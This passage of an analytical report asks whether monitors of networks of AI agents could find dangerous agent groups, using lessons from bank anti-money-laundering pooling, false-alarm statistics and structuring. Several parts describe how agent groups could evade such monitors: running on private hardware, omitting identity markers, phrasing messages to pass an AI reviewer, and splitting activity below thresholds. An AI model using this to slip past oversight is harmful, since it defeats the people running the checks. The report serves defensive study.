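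A cloud company knows its customers better than it knows their agents, and the United States has begun to regulate on the basis of who those customers are. Since 19 November 2026, a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Anyone complying has to find out who uses the chips remotely, and a government could build on that knowledge. But the rule targets large amounts of computing power and the nationality of the companies that receive it. It doesn't show which agents deal with one another, and a dangerous team of agents might need only a few machines.

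Payment systems have what Skingsley (2025), in *Working together to ensure financial integrity*, calls a "bird's eye view" of payers and payees. This view misses connections between agents that don't pay one another, such as the four that formed the cluster in the financial-report example.

Identity registries could link the other observers' records, but they are the least developed of the five. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards are mature. A decentralised identifier is a name whose owner can prove control of it without a central authority, and a verifiable credential is a signed statement, for instance that a certain company owns a certain agent. However, there is no issuer that everybody trusts. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free, automated security certificates, but nobody has the funding or standing to do the same for agents. Commercial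 platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer.

Cancelling an identifier is also difficult, because without a central provider nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Current systems avoid this problem by using credentials that expire quickly, which suit short tasks better than agents that run for months. An agent can also identify itself to websites through a marker such as Web Bot Auth, but an owner who wants to hide an agent will leave the marker out.

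Without a registry, a monitor may not be able to tell which agents share an owner. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind the more than 1.5 million agents on the forum Moltbook. If those owners account for all the agents, each has about 88 on average. A monitor that treated each account as an independent party would badly misread the graph.

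Private hardware is the largest gap. Anyone with suitable computers can download a model and run it without a provider or a cloud company. If all the members of a group run this way and exchange messages privately, none of the five observers records any link between them. The group becomes visible only when it deals with others, for instance by buying a service or attacking a target. In the example with three providers, the pool would miss both ends of only 1% of links, but that 1% could include a careful criminal's entire team.

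For now, premise 3 holds for groups inside one company's systems. It could also hold across a few large providers if they pooled their records, but it fails for groups that avoid those providers.

### What banks gained by pooling their records

Each bank also sees only part of the network, and banks have been trying for several years to pool their records. BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) measured the possible gain from pooling on artificial data containing complex laundering schemes that spanned banks and countries. It compared a siloed view, in which each bank analysed its own data, with a national view and a cross-border view.

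When each bank used only its own data, simple rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and machine learning found more than twice as many. A graph neural network using data pooled across borders found about 80%. Compared with the single-bank rules, machine learning also produced about 40% fewer false alarms on single-bank data and about 75% fewer on nationally pooled data. So a large part of the improvement came from better software, and the rest came from pooling.

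The project then repeated the test with privacy protection. Its first choice was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Encrypting everything this way made the data too large to process, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore encrypted only personal details, such as account identifiers, and added random noise to the payment data. Some arrangements also used federated learning, in which each participant trains a detector on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the detector.

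| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fewer false alarms than siloed rules |
|---|---|---|
| One pool for all countries | about 75% | about 80% |
| National pools, detector trained jointly across borders | about 70% | over 75% |
| National pools only | about 60% | nearly as many as with one pool |
| No pools, detector trained jointly | slightly under 70% | 40% |

Comparing the best protected result with the best unprotected one suggests that privacy protection lowered recall by about five percentage points. The last row, which is more relevant to monitoring agents, shows that banks that shared only a detector became better at recognising individual launderers but often missed the connections between them. Joint training improves each bank's judgement of the data it already has, but it does not combine the partial records that two banks hold of a link between them. A monitor of agents is looking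 for groups, so missing these connections would be a serious problem.

How much pooling helps in practice remains uncertain. In *Project Hertha*, the network view added only five percentage points. BIS's *Project Aurora* called for trials with real payments alongside existing methods. When it entered a second phase in July 2025, the organisers were still collecting case studies of real use.

Dutch banks had by then tried pooling data on real payments. *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020) reports that five of them founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020 to look for unusual payments between their institutions, starting with corporate clients. According to Computer Weekly, the five handled 9.8 billion payments a year. Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* ("What a new European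 law means for Dutch banks' progressive approach to money laundering") describes large-scale joint monitoring as already under way.

A government bill would have gone further and sent all Dutch account holders' transactions through one central database. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objected in October 2022 that this would "open the door to unprecedented mass surveillance", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022). The government narrowed the plan by setting a €100 limit, restricting it to the five largest banks for the time being, and replacing personal details with codes. In a July 2023 letter, the authority still objected to continuous, untargeted monitoring with the data stored centrally at a private body (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023).

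European law settled the dispute. The finance minister told parliament that TMNL did not meet the European Union's new money-laundering rules, Nextens reports. The regulation lets banks set up a joint facility for sharing data, but Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* notes that it limits whose transactions the facility may cover. According to Nextens, the facility may cover only high-risk customers. The banks decided to wind TMNL down in July 2024, according to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024). They gave the legal conflict as their reason, so the closure is not evidence that pooling failed to find launderers.

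Singapore took a narrower approach from the start. In April 2024, its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched COSMIC, a platform to let six large banks warn each other of suspicious activities (MAS, 2024). A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer's warning signs pass a set threshold, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. The platform initially covered misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation.

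Fintech News Singapore reports that COSMIC has led banks to file additional suspicious activity reports, close a significant number of accounts and identify suspicious networks. These results come without figures, so they can't be compared with Aurora's. Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* notes that the Financial Action Task Force recommended expanding the platform in its 2026 evaluation. MAS plans to add more banks and more types of crime within two years.

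Europe is moving in Singapore's direction. The new EU rules provide for "partnerships for information sharing", according to Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025). Statewatch's *More profiling and surveillance under new EU anti-money laundering rules* reports that the rules come into force in July 2027.

TMNL pooled payments and then searched them for suspicious patterns, whereas COSMIC requires a bank to suspect a customer before sharing information. A platform like COSMIC could therefore find a dangerous group of agents only if at least one member looked suspicious on its own. Suppose each member of a seven-agent group has a 20% chance of being flagged by its provider, independently of the others. At least one member will be flagged in 79% of such groups, and its provider can then ask other companies about that agent's contacts. If the chance is 2%, this happens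 in only 13% of groups. A group whose members all do innocent-looking pieces of a harmful job would be closer to the second case, and Tomašev and colleagues proposed watching the graph to catch such groups.

### Privacy, trade secrets and theft

The Dutch authority's objection is stronger for agents than for payments, because an agent's messages may contain its owner's medical questions, legal problems or unreleased designs. A pooled monitor would collect such messages from everyone to find a few dangerous groups. The Dutch banks' association (NVB) concedes in *NextGen Poortwachters* ("next-generation gatekeepers") that even payment monitoring makes many customers feel watched.

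Supporters of pooling can reply that a monitor does not need names. Aurora's detectors found about three-quarters of the launderers in protected data. But BIS warns that encrypted data are not necessarily anonymous. Anyone with the key can restore the identities, outside information can help identify people despite the added noise, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct original data from the updates that participants share in federated learning.

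A monitor that could never identify anyone would also be useless, because someone has to investigate the owner after an alert. Privacy therefore depends on who holds the key and when they may use it. One body could analyse the coded graph while another held the key and released an identity only when the evidence met a legal standard.

But coded data suit payments better than agents. Laundering detectors rely heavily on amounts and times, which remain useful after a little noise is added. A coded graph of agents leaves out the content of their messages, which would distinguish the conference team from the break-in team. Providers could use a pooled, coded graph to choose groups, then read only those groups' messages. That would expose far fewer people, but it would work only if the graph were good enough to choose the right groups, which nobody has shown.

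Companies have their own reasons to refuse to share records of what their agents do, since these would show competitors who their suppliers are and how their products divide up the work. A provider also has little to gain on its own from watching groups that extend beyond its systems. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method that BIS mentions but did not test, can reduce the first problem. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest, so two providers could match their halves of shared links while keeping other customers' records private. But it doesn't give providers an incentive to look. The Dutch banks were competitors too, but each already had a legal duty to look for laundering, and model providers have no equivalent duty to look for dangerous groups.

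A central pool would also attract thieves. BIS calls such a collection of data a potential "honeypot" and expects organised criminals, insiders and hostile states to attack it, infiltrate it and try to corrupt the data. A pool of agent records would also help criminals assemble a capable team, because it would list agents, their skills and their usual partners. Reid and colleagues add that agents themselves might attack or capture the systems that verify them.

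Several smaller pools of data would limit what one intruder could steal. In Aurora, national pools with a jointly trained detector found only about five percentage points fewer launderers than a single international pool, but each national pool showed only the part of a network inside its own country. Separate pools of data on agents would also hide groups of agents whose activity was split between them.

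Singapore accepted a central observer but restricted what it holds. MAS can see everything banks share on COSMIC, partly to check that they use it properly, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*. Banks may pass the information on only in narrow circumstances, such as a court order or a police request, and auditors periodically check the platform's security. A thief who broke into COSMIC would find information about customers who had already raised suspicion, but not everyone else's everyday payments.

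## Rare events and the cost of false alarms

Even a monitor that held every provider's records would have to find a few dangerous clusters among a great many harmless ones. Premise 4 is that it can do so at a bearable cost. The rarer dangerous clusters are, the harder this is, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when almost every cluster is harmless.

### How much an alert proves

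Let D mean that a cluster is dangerous and A that the monitor raises an alert about it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged cluster is dangerous:

P(D given A) = P(A given D) × P(D) ÷ P(A)

P(A given D) is the detector's recall and P(D) is the base rate. P(A) is the sum of two probabilities. The probability that a cluster is both dangerous and flagged is recall × base rate, and the probability that it is both harmless and flagged is false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate). Putting these terms into Bayes' rule gives the precision formula from the earlier bank example.

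A shorter version uses odds. Dividing the probability that a flagged cluster is dangerous by the probability that it is harmless cancels P(A) and leaves

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

An alert from a given detector therefore multiplies the odds by the same number, whatever the base rate. INFORMS (2025), a professional society for operations research, recommends Bayes' rule to bank investigators and illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that 1% of people have. The odds of illness start at 1 to 99 and a positive result multiplies them by 99, so a person who tests positive is as likely to be healthy as ill. If only one person in 100,000 had the disease, about 1,010 of every 1,011 positive results would be wrong.

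### Ten dangerous clusters in a million

*Project Hertha*, the simulation of eight banks, supplies figures for a fairly good detector. At the setting that flagged 10,000 accounts, the payment system's detector found 51% of the illicit accounts and 27% of its alerts were correct, with a base rate of 1%. Rearranging the formula for precision gives its false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = recall × base rate × (1 − precision) ÷ [precision × (1 − base rate)]

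= 0.51 × 0.01 × 0.73 ÷ (0.27 × 0.99) = 0.0139, or about 1.4%

An alert from this detector multiplies the odds by 0.51 ÷ 0.0139, or about 37.

If a detector of the same quality examined a million clusters of agents, ten of them dangerous, it would find about five of the ten and raise about 13,900 false alarms, so only one alert in 2,700 would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct, it could raise only about five false alarms. That requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 200,000, some 2,700 times lower than the detector's actual rate.

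The figure of ten is an assumption, since nobody has counted dangerous clusters. The table keeps the detector the same and changes only the base rate.

| Dangerous clusters per million | Found | False alarms | Alerts for each dangerous cluster found | False-alarm rate needed for half the alerts to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 13,928 | 27,300 | 1 in 2 million |
| 10 | 5 | 13,928 | 2,700 | 1 in 200,000 |
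| 100 | 51 | 13,927 | 270 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 13,914 | 28 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 13,789 | 4 | 1 in 190 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because almost all the clusters are harmless in every row. Which row is realistic depends partly on what counts as dangerous. If the term covers any cluster that could break into a defended network, and many ordinary teams run models strong enough to do that, the base rate could be 1% or higher. But most correct alerts would then concern groups that nobody intends to misuse, such as the conference team or a security company's agents. If the term covers only groups that are likely to use the ability, the base rate may be far below one in 100,000.

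The example also overstates the monitor's performance, because *Project Hertha*'s detector was trained on labelled cases. With ten dangerous clusters in a million, a detector only as good as the project's unsupervised one would raise about 9,500 false alarms and probably find none of the ten.

These figures describe a single scan, but groups of agents change quickly, so a monitor would have to repeat the scan. If it scanned every week and flagged different harmless clusters each time, it would raise about 724,000 false alarms a year. If it kept flagging the same harmless clusters, investigators could clear each one once and not review it again until its members or tools changed.

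### What becomes of a bank's alerts

Banks have coped with a high share of wrong alerts for decades. In 2017, nineteen large American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts, according to *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, the banks' own research and lobbying group. That is close to the ratio in the table for a base rate of one in a thousand. Some of the banks also recorded whether police followed up on a report, and the median rate was 4%. If that rate held for all nineteen banks, police would have followed up on about one alert in 625.

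Other estimates are similar but vary widely. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), which draws on 63 interviews and on industry surveys, puts the share of alerts that become reports at between 2% and 10%. It quotes figures from the accounting firm EY of 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate clients, 1% for wealthy private clients and 0.2% in capital markets. EY (2018) found no improvement since 2014. By contrast, Redhead's interviewees estimated that when bank employees raise a concern themselves, between 50% and 60% of cases become reports, because the employee has already ruled out obvious explanations. A monitor of agents might likewise get better leads from the people and companies that deal with a suspicious group than from its graph.

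The share of reports that the police use is harder to establish. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which found that about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study estimated that the police use 1% to 2% immediately. In the United States, agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affect their cases, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) gives a more precise figure, but for a different kind of report. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, and the police opened about 5.4% of these reports in the main government database between 2014 and 2023.

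Bank reports look more useful when measured by how many investigations use them, instead of how many reports lead to an investigation. More than 72% of staff at six federal agencies told auditors that they had used bank reports in their investigations, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Officials searched the database 63.9 million times that year, although a search does not show that anyone found something useful. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to bank reports of some kind. In FinCEN's own survey, 91% of users who search the data called the results valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what this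 shows.

Both sets of figures can be right, because with millions of reports on file, most can go unread while the police still find something on nearly every suspect they look up. Among the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in 2025, 88.6% had a main suspect who already appeared in a bank report, but only 11.7% of investigations had started from one. So bank reports mostly help investigators who already have a suspect. A monitor of AI agents would have to point out groups that nobody suspects yet, which bank reports do less often.

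Banks themselves doubt that more reports bring more arrests. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, argues in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that the value of reports has not grown in proportion to their number. It blames this partly on the expectation that a new detector must flag every case that the old one led the bank to report, which makes the new one raise too many alerts. It also blames the fear of fines, which leads banks to report whatever they cannot prove innocent.

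### Where the 95% comes from

Papers on money laundering often state that 95% of alerts are wrong, and most take the figure from other sources. The BIS Innovation Hub writes that the share may be as high as 95% at many banks and cites *Transaction monitoring in anti-money laundering* by Oztas, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2024), a study based on interviews with eight specialists. Jensen and Iosifidis write in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) that the share can exceed 98%, citing a single source. Redhead's range of 70% to 95% comes from reports, one of them from 2010, by EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey, consultancies that advise banks on monitoring systems.

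Such numbers can be imprecise and hard to compare. *Global AML Insight Series* (2010), a survey by EY and ACAMS, the professional association of anti-money-laundering specialists, asked roughly fifty compliance officers to estimate what share of their alerts was productive. The average answer was 24%, but more than half said 10% or less, so a few high estimates raised the average. The survey counted an alert as productive if it deserved an investigation, even if the investigation found nothing. Redhead's sources count an alert as wrong only if the investigator sees nothing unusual or suspicious. A bank could therefore get quite different percentages from the same alerts, depending on which definition it used.

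Direct counts are rarer, but they support a figure in this range. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) used about a year of records from a real bank, with around half a million flagged transfers between 400,000 accounts. Fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts were suspicious. The American banks' 16 million alerts and 640,000 reports imply that about 96% of alerts led to no report, although one report can cover several alerts.

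In all these counts, however, an alert is considered correct if it led to a report. Banks file reports on suspicion and, as Jensen and Iosifidis note, seldom learn the outcome. Some reported customers are innocent, and investigators close some alerts about real launderers. So 95% is a reasonable estimate of how often an investigator's work ends without a report, but nobody knows what share of flagged customers is innocent.

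The figure also cannot be applied to agents, because it depends on the base rate as well as the detector's quality. Suppose a bank's software finds half the launderers and 95% of its alerts are wrong. If 1% of customers launder money, the software flags almost 10% of innocent customers. If 0.1% do, it flags only about 1% of them, so it is a much better detector even though the same share of its alerts are wrong.

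### What the false alarms cost

The nineteen banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance with money-laundering law, or $150 per alert. This overstates the cost of an alert, because the money also paid for checks on new customers and other duties. Most of the expense is labour. A specialist at a software vendor told Redhead that handling an alert typically accounts for over 90% of its cost. Alerts that become reports take far longer than the rest. Banks spend 21.41 staff hours on each report, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024), while FinCEN estimated 1.98. The institute counted review and oversight, surveyed only fifteen large banks, and campaigns for lighter rules, so its figure is probably at the high end.

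At $150 each, the 13,900 alerts in the example would cost about $2.1 million to review, or roughly $410,000 for each dangerous cluster found. That would be cheap if it prevented an attack on a hospital's network. But $150 pays for a quick look at a payment history, and judging what a group of agents can do may cost much more. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. If every alert needed as much, one scan would cost about $5.6 billion. The true figure is surely somewhere in between, since most alerts would need only a brief check. Where it falls in that range matters more to premise 4 than the number of false alarms does.

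False alarms also cause investigators to overlook true cases. If the team can review only 1,000 of the 13,900 alerts and picks them at random, it has about a 31% chance of reaching at least one of the five dangerous clusters. Redhead describes American cases in which banks reduced alerts by setting their thresholds to suit the number of investigators they had, and so missed activity they should have reported.

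False alarms also harm customers. The student who collected £9,400 for a group holiday may lose her account if the bank decides she is not worth the trouble. The bank is not allowed to tell her about a report, so she cannot correct the mistake. There are few figures on how often innocent customers lose their accounts. The closest are for American cannabis businesses, which are legal in many states but not under federal law, so banks routinely report on them. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), about 80% of these reports flag nothing suspicious, and about 13% record that the bank has ended the relationship. The reports do not show how many of those customers had broken any rule besides the federal ban, and the industry's unusual legal position makes it a poor guide to other customers.

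For agents, the equivalent harm would be stopping a legitimate team in the middle of its work. If each cluster has ten agents, the false alarms in the example cover about 139,000 agents, some of which may be running deliveries or scheduling patients. With 2,700 false alarms for each correct alert, stopping every flagged cluster makes sense only if each correct stop prevents at least 2,700 times the cost of a wrongful one, or about $27 million in harm if a wrongful stop costs $10,000. Some cyberattacks cause losses on that scale, but most clusters that could carry one out would never have tried. On these numbers, an alert can justify investigating a cluster but not shutting it down automatically.

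### Screening in stages

The usual way to make a search for rare events manageable is to follow a quick, crude test with more careful ones. Banks already do this. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes one bank that runs every payment through 70 to 100 rules, then uses a random forest to score some of the resulting alerts. In one trial, the bank automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, and a separate team checked the closed ones for mistakes. Later in the process, US police and prosecutors in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to pick out the reports worth pursuing, according to the IRS, the tax authority.

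Eddin and colleagues at the software company Feedzai measured how much a second stage can achieve. They trained a program on the older alerts from their bank and tested it on the most recent 30%. It removed 80% of the false alarms and kept over 90% of the alerts that had led to reports. Without information from the graph, it kept close to 80% of those alerts. Counting how many partners each account and its neighbours dealt with added almost 12 percentage points. A program at the Norwegian bank DNB did less well, cutting manual reviews by 51% while detecting 80% of suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025).

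If a second stage as good as Feedzai's examined the 13,900 flagged clusters, it would keep 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. That would multiply the odds that a flagged cluster is dangerous by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. The table shows the effect of adding more stages of the same quality.

| Further stages | Dangerous clusters left | Harmless clusters left | Share of alerts that are correct |
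|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.1 | 13,928 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2,786 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 111 | 3% |
| 6 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 75% |

One further stage removes most of the work but still leaves about 600 false alarms for every dangerous cluster. With six further stages, most of the remaining alerts are correct, but the monitor has lost nearly half of the dangerous clusters that the first detector found. In total, it misses seven of the original ten.

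The calculation assumes that the stages make their mistakes independently, so a harmless cluster that has looked dangerous to five stages is no more likely than any other harmless cluster to look dangerous to a sixth. In practice it is more likely, because some harmless clusters closely resemble dangerous ones. If one in twenty of the harmless clusters resembles a dangerous one in every respect that the stages examine, about 700 false alarms will remain however many stages the monitor adds. These might well include a security company's agents, whose messages, tools and test results would all resemble an attacker's.

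Each stage should therefore use a different kind of evidence, starting with the graph, then the messages, and finally a sealed test of the agents. The test should produce few false alarms about capability, but someone would still have to ask the supposed client whether the team had permission to attack.

The success of Feedzai's second stage is also little evidence of how well the first stage works. The program received only accounts that the bank's rules had already flagged, so its data did not include launderers whom the rules missed. Likewise, no later stage can recover the five dangerous clusters that the first detector missed in the example.

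### Ranking instead of a threshold

An operator can avoid the flood of alerts by sorting clusters by risk score and investigating from the top until the budget runs out. In *Project Hertha*, 95% of the 500 riskiest accounts were illicit. Being on that list multiplies an account's odds of being illicit by about 1,900, compared with 37 for the list of 10,000. If ten of a million clusters were dangerous, an equally good cutoff would produce a list of about 50 clusters, which a small team could examine in depth and which would include, on average, one of the ten.

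This is a far better use of reviewers' time than checking 13,900 alerts, but it leaves nine dangerous clusters uninvestigated. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the monitor is for. The Wolfsberg Group recommends that banks accept some missed cases in return for more useful reports, and says that pursuing 100% recall is likely to make a system ineffective. For AI agents, finding one dangerous cluster in ten would give little protection if a single missed cluster could shut down a power grid.

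Ranking also works only as well as the score. It always produces a top 50, even in a week with no dangerous cluster, so being on the list is weak evidence of danger by itself. For agents, the score could take into account how much harm a cluster could do, for example by ranking clusters that contain the strongest models first. This might work better than any measure of the graph's shape.

### AI investigators

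If investigation accounts for most of the cost of an alert, AI could remove most of that cost. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applies language models to an investigator's first decision, which is whether the activity is harmless, needs further monitoring, or should go to a full investigation. The model receives the rule that raised the alert, the period it covers, the bank's policies, and known patterns of money laundering. It must support its decision with evidence that an auditor can check, because a bank must be able to justify its decisions to a supervisor.

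Cheap review could change a monitor's design as well as its price. If an AI investigator could read a cluster's messages for a dollar, reading all million clusters would cost $1 million, and the monitor would no longer miss dangerous groups just because their graphs looked ordinary. But the investigator would then be the detector, and Bayes' rule would apply to it too. If it found nine of the ten dangerous clusters and wrongly flagged one harmless cluster in a thousand, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

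A thousand false alarms is manageable. If human investigators spent as long on each one as large American banks say they spend on a report, the work would take about 21,600 hours, or roughly a year for a dozen people. On the financial side, then, premise 4 could hold even when dangerous clusters are very rare. But this requires an AI investigator with much higher recall than *Project Hertha*'s detector and a false-alarm rate about fourteen times lower. Nobody has shown that an AI can judge groups of agents that well, and the AI agents that read transcripts for METR often made mistakes.

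Running the AI investigator twice would not solve this. Two copies of one model tend to misread the same message in the same way, so the second reading adds much less than an independent stage in the table does. An agent that learned to word its messages to get past one copy could get past all of them. A different model or a person would be a better check.

Some problems would remain even if review were cheap. Reading every cluster's messages would greatly increase the intrusion on privacy. Someone must also decide whether to pause a flagged group during the investigation. Pausing it nearly always stops harmless work, but letting it run gives a dangerous group more time to act. A fast review shortens the pause, and telling owners why the monitor paused their agents helps them clear up mistakes quickly. But the same explanation would show a criminal owner which behaviour to change.

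## Splitting activity to stay below a threshold

Criminal owners who learn what a monitor looks for can change how their agents behave. Premise 5 is that the monitor can still recognise a dangerous group after such changes. The simplest change is to split a large activity into pieces that each stay below a limit. Bankers call this structuring, and it has been a crime in the United States since 1986.

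### The $10,000 report

An American bank must file a currency transaction report with the Treasury when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set this figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO. Banks and other firms filed about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026).

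FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* describes two basic ways to avoid the report required for cash deposits over $10,000. A drug dealer with $28,000 in cash could deposit $9,900 on Monday, $9,900 on Tuesday and $8,200 on Wednesday, or could make several smaller deposits at different branches on one day. Launderers also recruit people, known as smurfs, to make small deposits for them, and some smurfs do not know they are helping a criminal. By the mid-1980s, splitting deposits to avoid the report had become enough of a problem that Congress outlawed it, according to Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer's *Searching for Smurfs* (2023). The ban applies even if the deposits never exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day, according to the regulation quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring*.

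The government has to show that a person split the cash, knew that banks must report large sums, and meant to avoid the report. In 1994 the Supreme Court added that the person must have known that splitting was illegal, but Congress then changed the law to remove that requirement. The money need not come from crime, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax authority, the IRS.

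### Bunching just below the line

When a reporting limit is published, launderers know the largest deposit that avoids a report. Jensen and colleagues point out that every extra deposit takes time and every extra helper adds risk, so a launderer who knows the limit will keep deposits just below it. For example, depositing $99,000 takes ten deposits of $9,900 but 33 deposits of $3,000.

Economists call the resulting pile of transactions bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to transactions whose sizes are far from the limit and use the curve to predict how many there would be near the limit if nobody were avoiding it. Jensen and colleagues then calculate

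bunching = (observed − predicted, just below the limit) + (predicted − observed, just above it)

Suppose a bank records 10,000 cash deposits. The curve predicts 400 between $5,000 and $10,000 and 200 between $10,000 and $20,000, but the actual numbers are 460 and 170. Bunching is then 60 + 30 = 90 deposits, or 0.9% of the total. Customers splitting 30 large deposits in half would produce this pattern.

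In *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?*, Nershi (2020) analysed trades on 23 cryptocurrency exchanges in eight countries over 34 days in the summer of 2020. Under an international standard adopted in 2019, exchanges were supposed to verify the identity of anyone trading 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Trades bunched strongly just below that limit, with between 3 and 18 times as many as expected from the curve, depending on the currencies involved. The same currency pairs showed no significant bunching below 700 or 1,300, which have no legal meaning, and exchanges in the United States showed none below 1,000.

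People also like round numbers, which could explain some of the bunching. Trades on the British exchange Extstock help test this because it applied its limit in euros whatever currency the customer wanted. When customers sold the cryptocurrency ether for euros, trades bunched just below €1,000. When they sold it for dollars, trades bunched around $1,115, just below what €1,000 was then worth. Trades of ether for Bitcoin, which did not trigger an identity check, showed no such bunching.

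Nershi acknowledges that some of these customers may only have wanted privacy, so bunching does not prove laundering. The published version of the study, *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025), again concludes that customers adjust their trades to avoid the check. Its estimates are mostly smaller, so the existence of the effect is better established than its size.

Banks also set their own secret thresholds for raising alerts. Jensen and colleagues studied roughly 300,000 transactions at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, and found no bunching just below two such thresholds. When the bank later abolished one of them, transaction sizes did not change significantly (p = 0.26).

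This suggests that launderers did not know the limits, though they may still have been laundering money. The test could also have missed a small leak, because in simulations it always detected splitting when launderers split 0.5% of transactions, but at 0.1% it failed on the smaller of two data sets. Danish bank customers also differ from cryptocurrency traders in many ways besides what they know about limits, so comparing the two studies gives only modest support for keeping limits secret.

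Launderers can also switch between structuring and other methods. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) reports a significant rise in structuring in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed many businesses that handle a lot of cash. It attributes the rise to criminals who had been mixing their own cash with these businesses' takings and suddenly needed another way to deposit it. A monitor that blocks one method should therefore expect some of the activity to shift to another.

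### Seizing money because of its pattern

IRS investigators used patterns of deposits to decide whose money to seize. In 2015 and 2016, TIGTA reviewed a random sample of 306 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure, which requires no criminal conviction. It dropped five cases that did not belong in the sample and could not establish where the money came from in another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases (91%), it found no sign that the money came from, or was connected to, any crime other than the structuring itself. Most of the owners were businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS had established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

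Investigators usually seized the money before asking the owner about it. TIGTA read the records of 229 interviews with owners, 210 of which took place after the seizure. In 54 cases, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted them to transactions under $10,000. In 43 of those cases, TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation.

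In 166 of the interviews, the owner admitted keeping transactions below $10,000 on purpose, some to avoid the paperwork and others on the advice of friends. The pattern was a fairly good sign of structuring but a poor sign of anything more serious. Only 47 of the 278 cases, or 17%, involved another offence, even with the tax violations included. A monitor of agents could make the same mistake by treating avoidance of a limit as evidence of danger. For example, a developer might keep a team of agents just below a spending limit because exceeding it would mean waiting a week for approval.

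The IRS changed its policy in October 2014, before the review. JD Supra's *IRS Will Adopt Common Sense Approach* reports that the IRS commissioner told lawmakers the agency would no longer seize legally earned money for structuring alone, outside exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures of this kind fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. Starting in June 2016, the IRS also sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back.

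Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that the IRS insisted it had never broken the law, and that the anti-structuring law does not distinguish between legal and illegal money. Critics therefore wanted Congress to change the anti-structuring law. A bill to restrict such seizures returned to Congress in April 2017 (Money Laundering Watch, 2017), and Congress enacted similar restrictions in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019.

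### Moving the line

Lowering a limit makes splitting more work. Someone with $9,900 in cash can stay below a $10,000 limit with one transaction but needs ten to stay below $1,000. A lower limit also affects many more ordinary customers. American authorities have struggled with this trade-off along the Mexican border.

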